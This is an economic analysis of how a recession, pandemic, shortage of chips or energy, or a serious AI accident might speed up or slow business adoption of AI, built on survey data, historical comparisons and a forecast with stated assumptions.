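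Other measures give much higher levels. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September. This figure covers businesses whose transactions the payments company Ramp can see, not a representative sample (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). Large firms also use AI more than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 percent of American firms used AI last winter, and that those firms employed 32 percent of workers.

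Surveys of employees show how often people use it. The table combines Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* with Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

| US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 53% | +8 points |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 32% | +9 points |
| Daily | 10% | 16% | +6 points |

Barrero and colleagues found that AI use is highest among people who split their week between home and the office, and lowest among those who work entirely on site. Hybrid workers also earn the most, so the difference may come from the kind of job they have.

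*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), based on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June, found that the share of organisations scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38 to 44 percent in a year. But the share of respondents who attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI stayed at 37 percent.

### What models can do and what firms use them for

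Models can already do far more office work than firms give them. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, describes a test built from tasks that take professionals an average of seven hours. On 220 of these tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as equal to or better than a human's 83 percent of the time. Yet Gallup found in May that only 14 percent of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

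Some of this gap reflects real obstacles. Tawil cites errors, brittleness and the difficulty of changing how an organisation works. *How Organizations Use AI*, a study of data from ChatGPT's business customers, similarly concludes that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment". *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that 11 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had integrated AI deeply into their business processes in 2025, and another 10 percent used it to produce goods or services.

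A crisis can change which of these obstacles firms are willing to overcome, although it cannot immediately make a model more capable. How long the change lasts should depend on the obstacle, as it did for earlier technologies.

| Use of AI | What holds it back | What would make a jump last | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat subscriptions | Habit, or not knowing whether it helps | Users find that it does help | London commuters' new routes |
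| Systems that require reorganised work | Staff time, software, new procedures | Going back is expensive | Home working |
| Uses that rules restrict | Licences, liability, payment rules | Lawmakers keep the new rules | Medicare telemedicine |

Chat subscriptions spread first because they are cheap to try. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 47 percent of respondents' organisations were scaling chatbots and about 20 percent were scaling agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own. Many of the people a crisis would push towards chatbots already know them, as was true of online shopping in 2020. About half of American employees have used AI at work in the past year and have some idea of what it can do. The other half could still learn from being forced to try it.

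Firms will probably be slower to reorganise work around AI after a disruption, but also less likely to undo the change. In the same survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a piece of software because it could build its own with AI coding tools. If such a firm gives up the tools, it has to buy software or hire programmers to maintain what it built. A firm that dismisses its customer-service staff and closes their office would likewise have to pay to rehire staff and reopen an office.

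The third group includes uses in medicine, law and finance where a licensed person must check or sign the work. In an emergency, a government could relax such requirements, as the US did with Medicare's limits on remote appointments. Hospitals might then hesitate to spend much on a system they may have to switch off when the exemption expires.

### A recession

In November 2024 Gita Gopinath, then second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, argued that AI would replace workers on a large scale only when a recession struck. She said that firms invest in the technology in good times but "hold on to workers", then lay them off in a recession, automate the task fully and do not rehire afterwards (Confino, *Recession could create an ‘abrupt shift’ in AI adoption*, 2024).

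Murat Tasci, an economist at the bank JPMorgan, made a related argument in August 2025, quoted in Axios' *The next jobs downturn could mean an AI-induced purge*. He said that adapting a business to automation is costly, but less so in a recession, because the lost production is worth less. This is the same argument made about factories reorganising during a slump, but applied to offices.

Of the two arguments, only Tasci's implies that AI deployment would jump in a recession, because firms would install AI during the downturn. In Gopinath's account, firms already have the AI when the recession begins, so job losses would jump even if adoption did not.

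Gopinath's argument holds only if firms employ many people whom AI has already made unnecessary. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. If AI has not raised output per worker, a firm that dismisses staff will produce less. Bonney and colleagues found that 66 percent of the firms they studied used AI to help with tasks, while only 2 percent had cut jobs.

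Managers may not notice all the time that AI saves. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing. A firm under pressure could discover that six people can now do the work of seven. However, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects much of the saved time to go into checking and supervising the AI. If so, the firm could dismiss fewer people.

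Tasci's argument applies best to systems that require firms to reorganise work. Training staff and redesigning procedures take time, which is less valuable when orders are down. Starting a chat subscription interrupts almost no work, so a recession hardly makes it less disruptive.

He also sees an "ominous" sign in who is unemployed. *This unprecedented shift in unemployment suggests AI could strand white-collar knowledge workers* (Ma, 2025) reports his finding that, for the first time, people from jobs such as engineering, design and law make up a larger share of the unemployed than people from jobs such as care and food preparation. Much of this shift may simply reflect growth in the first group of occupations, which has risen from 30 to nearly 45 percent of employment since the early 1980s. If these workers' risk of unemployment relative to the average worker had stayed the same, their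 share of the unemployed would still have risen by half.

Better evidence comes from Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, who studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. For each percentage point that national unemployment rose, employment in these occupations fell by an extra 4 percent over five years, as Lichtenberg reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers* (2026). A recession that raised unemployment by three points would go with an extra fall of about 12 percent. However, like the earlier evidence on routine jobs, these figures show when firms dismissed people, not when they installed the technology. Direct measures mostly show that adoption slows in bad times, as it did in German firms during the pandemic.

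The United States has not had a recession since ChatGPT came out in 2022, so evidence on AI use under economic stress is indirect. In May 2025, about a quarter of Texas firms told the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that they would use more automation or AI to offset higher tariffs. Around 85 percent of those firms already used AI. If they followed through, the cost shock would mainly increase AI use at firms that already had it, and the share of firms using AI would hardly change. However, the firms reported only intentions, and tariffs, unlike a recession, don't necessarily reduce sales.

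The autumn of 2026 provides another weak test of whether a softer economy quickly leads firms to replace people with AI. American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a rise of 90,000, and officials revised the two previous months down by 78,000. Yet announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, according to the figures Lichtenberg cites, when a quick shift to AI should have raised them. The test is weak because employers choose which reason to give and the slowdown was still mild.

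A recession would probably bring more layoffs connected with AI, but the case that it would speed up AI deployment is weaker. The German pattern seems most likely, with more small purchases that save money immediately and fewer large projects.

### A pandemic

If a pandemic closed offices again, it would affect AI use indirectly, through the changes firms make to work remotely. Office closures forced people to use video calls, but an accountant working at home can still do the accounts without a chatbot.

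Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, found that hiring more remote workers after COVID-19 led firms to mention generative AI in more of their later job adverts. Using American job adverts, he measured the share of each firm's jobs offered as remote or hybrid in 2021–2022 and the share of its adverts that mentioned generative AI in 2023–2024. Firms that offered remote work may have been keener on technology anyway, so he looked for firms under pressure to offer it because they recruited in labour markets where rival employers were likely to do so. An extra 10 percentage points of remote hiring due to this pressure raised the share of adverts mentioning generative AI by 0.4 percentage points, or by 0.7 points when he compared occupations within the same firm.

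The pandemic therefore affected AI adoption, even though most firms did not adopt AI until after the emergency. A retention ratio for home working would not capture this effect, because it covers only the technology that people took up during the crisis. Schubert attributes the effect partly to investments that remote work and AI both need, such as cloud systems and data security, and partly to the technical and managerial staff firms hired to make remote work possible.

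The effect was larger in firms that later ordered employees back to the office. Schubert reads these orders as a sign that remote work went badly, and suggests that the firms turned to AI to make up for the lost productivity. If so, remote work can encourage firms to use AI even when it goes badly. Job adverts show formal hiring but not how many existing employees use a chatbot, so the 0.4 points are not comparable with the Census Bureau's 8 points a year. The comparison between firms also leaves out any effect the pandemic had on all of them.

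A second pandemic would probably increase adoption less than the first, because many firms already have the laptops, cloud software and remote procedures they had to pay for in 2020. Changes to rules might have a larger effect. If a health service let AI systems answer patients or read scans with less supervision while doctors were ill, use could rise within weeks. As with telemedicine, later use would depend on whether the permission was renewed and whether anyone paid for the service.

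### A shortage of chips or energy

An installed robot keeps working when robot prices rise, but an AI model needs computing power for every answer, so a shortage can reduce current use as well as slow its growth. A shortage of new chips mainly slows growth, because the chips already in data centres still run. If electricity runs short, data centres may have to switch off equipment that customers are using.

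In either case, providers would have to raise prices or ration their services. About 20 percent of respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues' survey already say operating costs have limited their use of AI.

Suppose a firm pays £40 a month per employee for an AI service worth £60. If a shortage doubles the price to £80, the firm loses £20 a month per employee by keeping the service. If the service is a chat subscription, the firm will cancel at once and can return when the price falls. If the firm has reorganised its work around the service, and going back to the old procedures would cost £500 per employee, it will keep paying as long as it expects the shortage to last less than 25 months. A brief shortage would therefore mostly reduce the uses that are easy to cancel, and these would also recover fastest.

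Some responses to a computing shortage could outlast it. The oil shocks of the 1970s led to more efficient cars, and expensive computing would similarly give firms a reason to switch to smaller models or drop tasks not worth the cost. If prices later fell, the same budget would buy more AI than before the shortage.

The oil shock of 2026 did not noticeably slow AI adoption. The share of American businesses using AI rose from at most 20 percent in early May to 24.6 percent by October, while petrol was expensive. This is weak evidence of how a shortage of electricity or chips would affect adoption, because expensive petrol affects drivers far more than data centres.

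### A serious AI accident

The other three disruptions could increase or decrease AI use, but a serious accident would most likely reduce it, at least at first. A useful comparison is nuclear power after 11 March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan and three of its reactors melted down.

Japan had 54 reactors at the time, which produced roughly a quarter of its electricity. By May 2012 none was running, because operators had shut them for inspections and could not get approval to restart. A new regulator then introduced stricter standards for each reactor. By the end of 2024 only 14 had restarted, and nuclear power supplied about 9 percent of the country's electricity. If the share would otherwise have stayed at 25 percent, 64 percent of the loss remained after more than 13 years. The true gap was probably larger, since in 2010 the government had planned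 to raise the share to about half by 2030.

Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and closed the last three in April 2023. But a 2002 law had already provided for an end to nuclear power in the early 2020s. The government had extended the reactors' lives only in late 2010 and reversed that decision after the accident, so Fukushima changed little compared with the 2002 plan. China stopped approving new reactors for about a year and a half, then resumed and built more than any other country.

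The same accident led to a long shutdown, a return to an earlier plan and a pause. Governments' later decisions seem to have mattered more than the direct damage, which was confined to one part of Japan.

An AI accident could produce a similar range of outcomes. Suppose an agent that controls part of a power grid causes a long blackout. Regulators might suspend that one model, all agents in essential services, or all agents until they pass a new test. If regulators suspended only the one model, many customers could switch to another supplier within days, whereas an electricity company can't replace a reactor that quickly. If all agents had to pass a new test, approval could become the bottleneck, as it did in Japan. People who use a chatbot to draft letters might hardly change what they do.

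The consequences of an AI accident would also depend on whether firms still had an alternative to AI. After the Fukushima accident, Japan could burn more imported gas because it still had the power stations. A firm that had dismissed the staff who used to do a task might be unable to return the work to people, so an accident could be more disruptive after years of extensive AI use than it would be now.

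### A forecast with stated assumptions

The following calculation starts with 25 percent of American businesses using AI and assumes that, without a crisis, this share would rise by 8 points a year, reaching 41 percent after two years. Businesses' own forecasts give a rough check on that rate. They expect 28.2 percent to use AI within six months, which implies a rise of 6.4 points a year. TechInformed describes government research which found that such forecasts had become fairly accurate by late 2025, but the latest share was 2.3 points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. If they are underestimating by as much again, the rise is about 11 points a year, so 8 is a reasonable middle value.

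Suppose a crisis immediately lifts the share by 10 points, to 35 percent. This is a generous assumption, roughly equal to the share of German firms that made an office investment because of the pandemic. The table applies three retention ratios, each close to a ratio observed for an earlier technology.

| Retention ratio | Similar case | Gap after two years | Share using AI | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
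| 10% | Online shopping | 1 point | 42% | 1.5 months |
| 35% | Home working after Australia's extra lockdowns | 3.5 points | 44.5% | 5 months |
| 80% | Remote mental health care | 8 points | 49% | 12 months |

Even if four-fifths of a large jump in AI adoption lasted, adoption would be only a year ahead of its trend, because the trend is steep. When growth is twice as fast, the same gap equals half as many months of growth.

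| Growth of the trend (points a year) | Lead with 10% retained | With 35% retained | With 80% retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (US home working before 2020) | 3 years | 10.5 years | 24 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 21 months | 4 years |
| 8 (AI in 2026) | 1.5 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| 16 | 3 weeks | 2.6 months | 6 months |

On the current trend, AI adoption would take five years to rise 40 percentage points, to 65 percent of all businesses. A claim of "five years in eight weeks" would require the same rise in eight weeks.

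A straight line is a simplification. If adoption instead follows an S-curve that has a ceiling of 80 percent and matches today's level and pace of adoption, it would reach about 43 percent after two years and be growing faster than it is today. The middle case would then give a lead of about 4.6 months, so the shape of the curve matters little over this period.

In a second case, a recession halves investment in AI for two years. If adoption slows in proportion, it grows by 4 points a year and reaches 33 percent instead of 41, which puts it 12 months behind trend. Adoption could slow by less, since a chatbot costs little, or by more, to a third of its normal pace, as the adoption of frontier technology did in Germany. The next table shows these outcomes and the 10-point jump from the first case, in months ahead of the trend (+) or behind it (−).

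| Growth during the slump | No jump | Jump, 10% retained | Jump, 35% retained | Jump, 80% retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | −6 | −4.5 | −1 | +6 |
| 4 points a year | −12 | −10.5 | −7 | 0 |
| 2.7 points a year | −16 | −14.5 | −11 | −4 |

If growth halves, 80 percent of the jump has to last just to bring adoption back to the trend. Anyone who expects a recession to speed up deployment therefore has to believe that the jump will be large and lasting, or that investment will hold up. Companies worldwide are spending more than $1 trillion on AI in 2026, according to Lichtenberg, mostly to build capacity that others will use. If they cut that spending, existing data centres would keep running, so the effect on businesses' use of AI might be delayed.

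The same framework applies to a serious accident. If adoption stopped growing for 18 months and then resumed its old pace, as China's approvals roughly did, it would remain 18 months behind its earlier trend. If adoption fell and stayed down, as in Japan, the lag would grow every year, so a single number of months would not describe it well.

These figures all measure whether a business uses AI at all. Daily use by employees is at 16 percent and growing by 6 points a year, so a remaining gap of 3.5 points in daily use would equal 7 months of growth.

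### Where the comparison may fail

The technology behind home working and online shopping changed fairly little while researchers were measuring whether the habits lasted. AI could be far more capable two years after a crisis than at its start, so the adoption trend may change too. If better models doubled growth in use from 8 to 16 points a year, researchers who simply extended the old trend would attribute the whole difference to the crisis. Comparing firms hit harder by the crisis with firms hit less would remove most of this error, because both groups would have access to the same new models.

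Improvements in AI also weaken two of the mechanisms that made earlier jumps in adoption last or fade. Someone disappointed by a poor chatbot in 2023 has a reason to try again in 2027, whereas a commuter who disliked a bus route one year would probably dislike it the next. Firms may also have to replace a system they installed in a crisis before they recover its cost, so set-up costs would tie them to it for less time.

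For the same reason, adopting AI late may harm a firm less than adopting earlier technologies late did. A firm that waits a year installs a better system and can copy what worked elsewhere. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* reports that among large American firms that integrated AI deeply, profits dipped before they rose (a "J-curve"). Firms that wait might avoid some of that dip. But they miss a year of learning how to organise work around AI, and Schubert's results suggest that such experience makes the next technology easier to adopt.

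A fall in investment could slow adoption for longer than the second case allows, because the same money pays for research and for the computing power to train new models. Suppose adoption grows by 4 points a year for two years, then by 6 instead of the original 8 because the models have improved less. After four years, adoption would be 12 points, or 18 months, behind the original trend, and the gap would still be growing.
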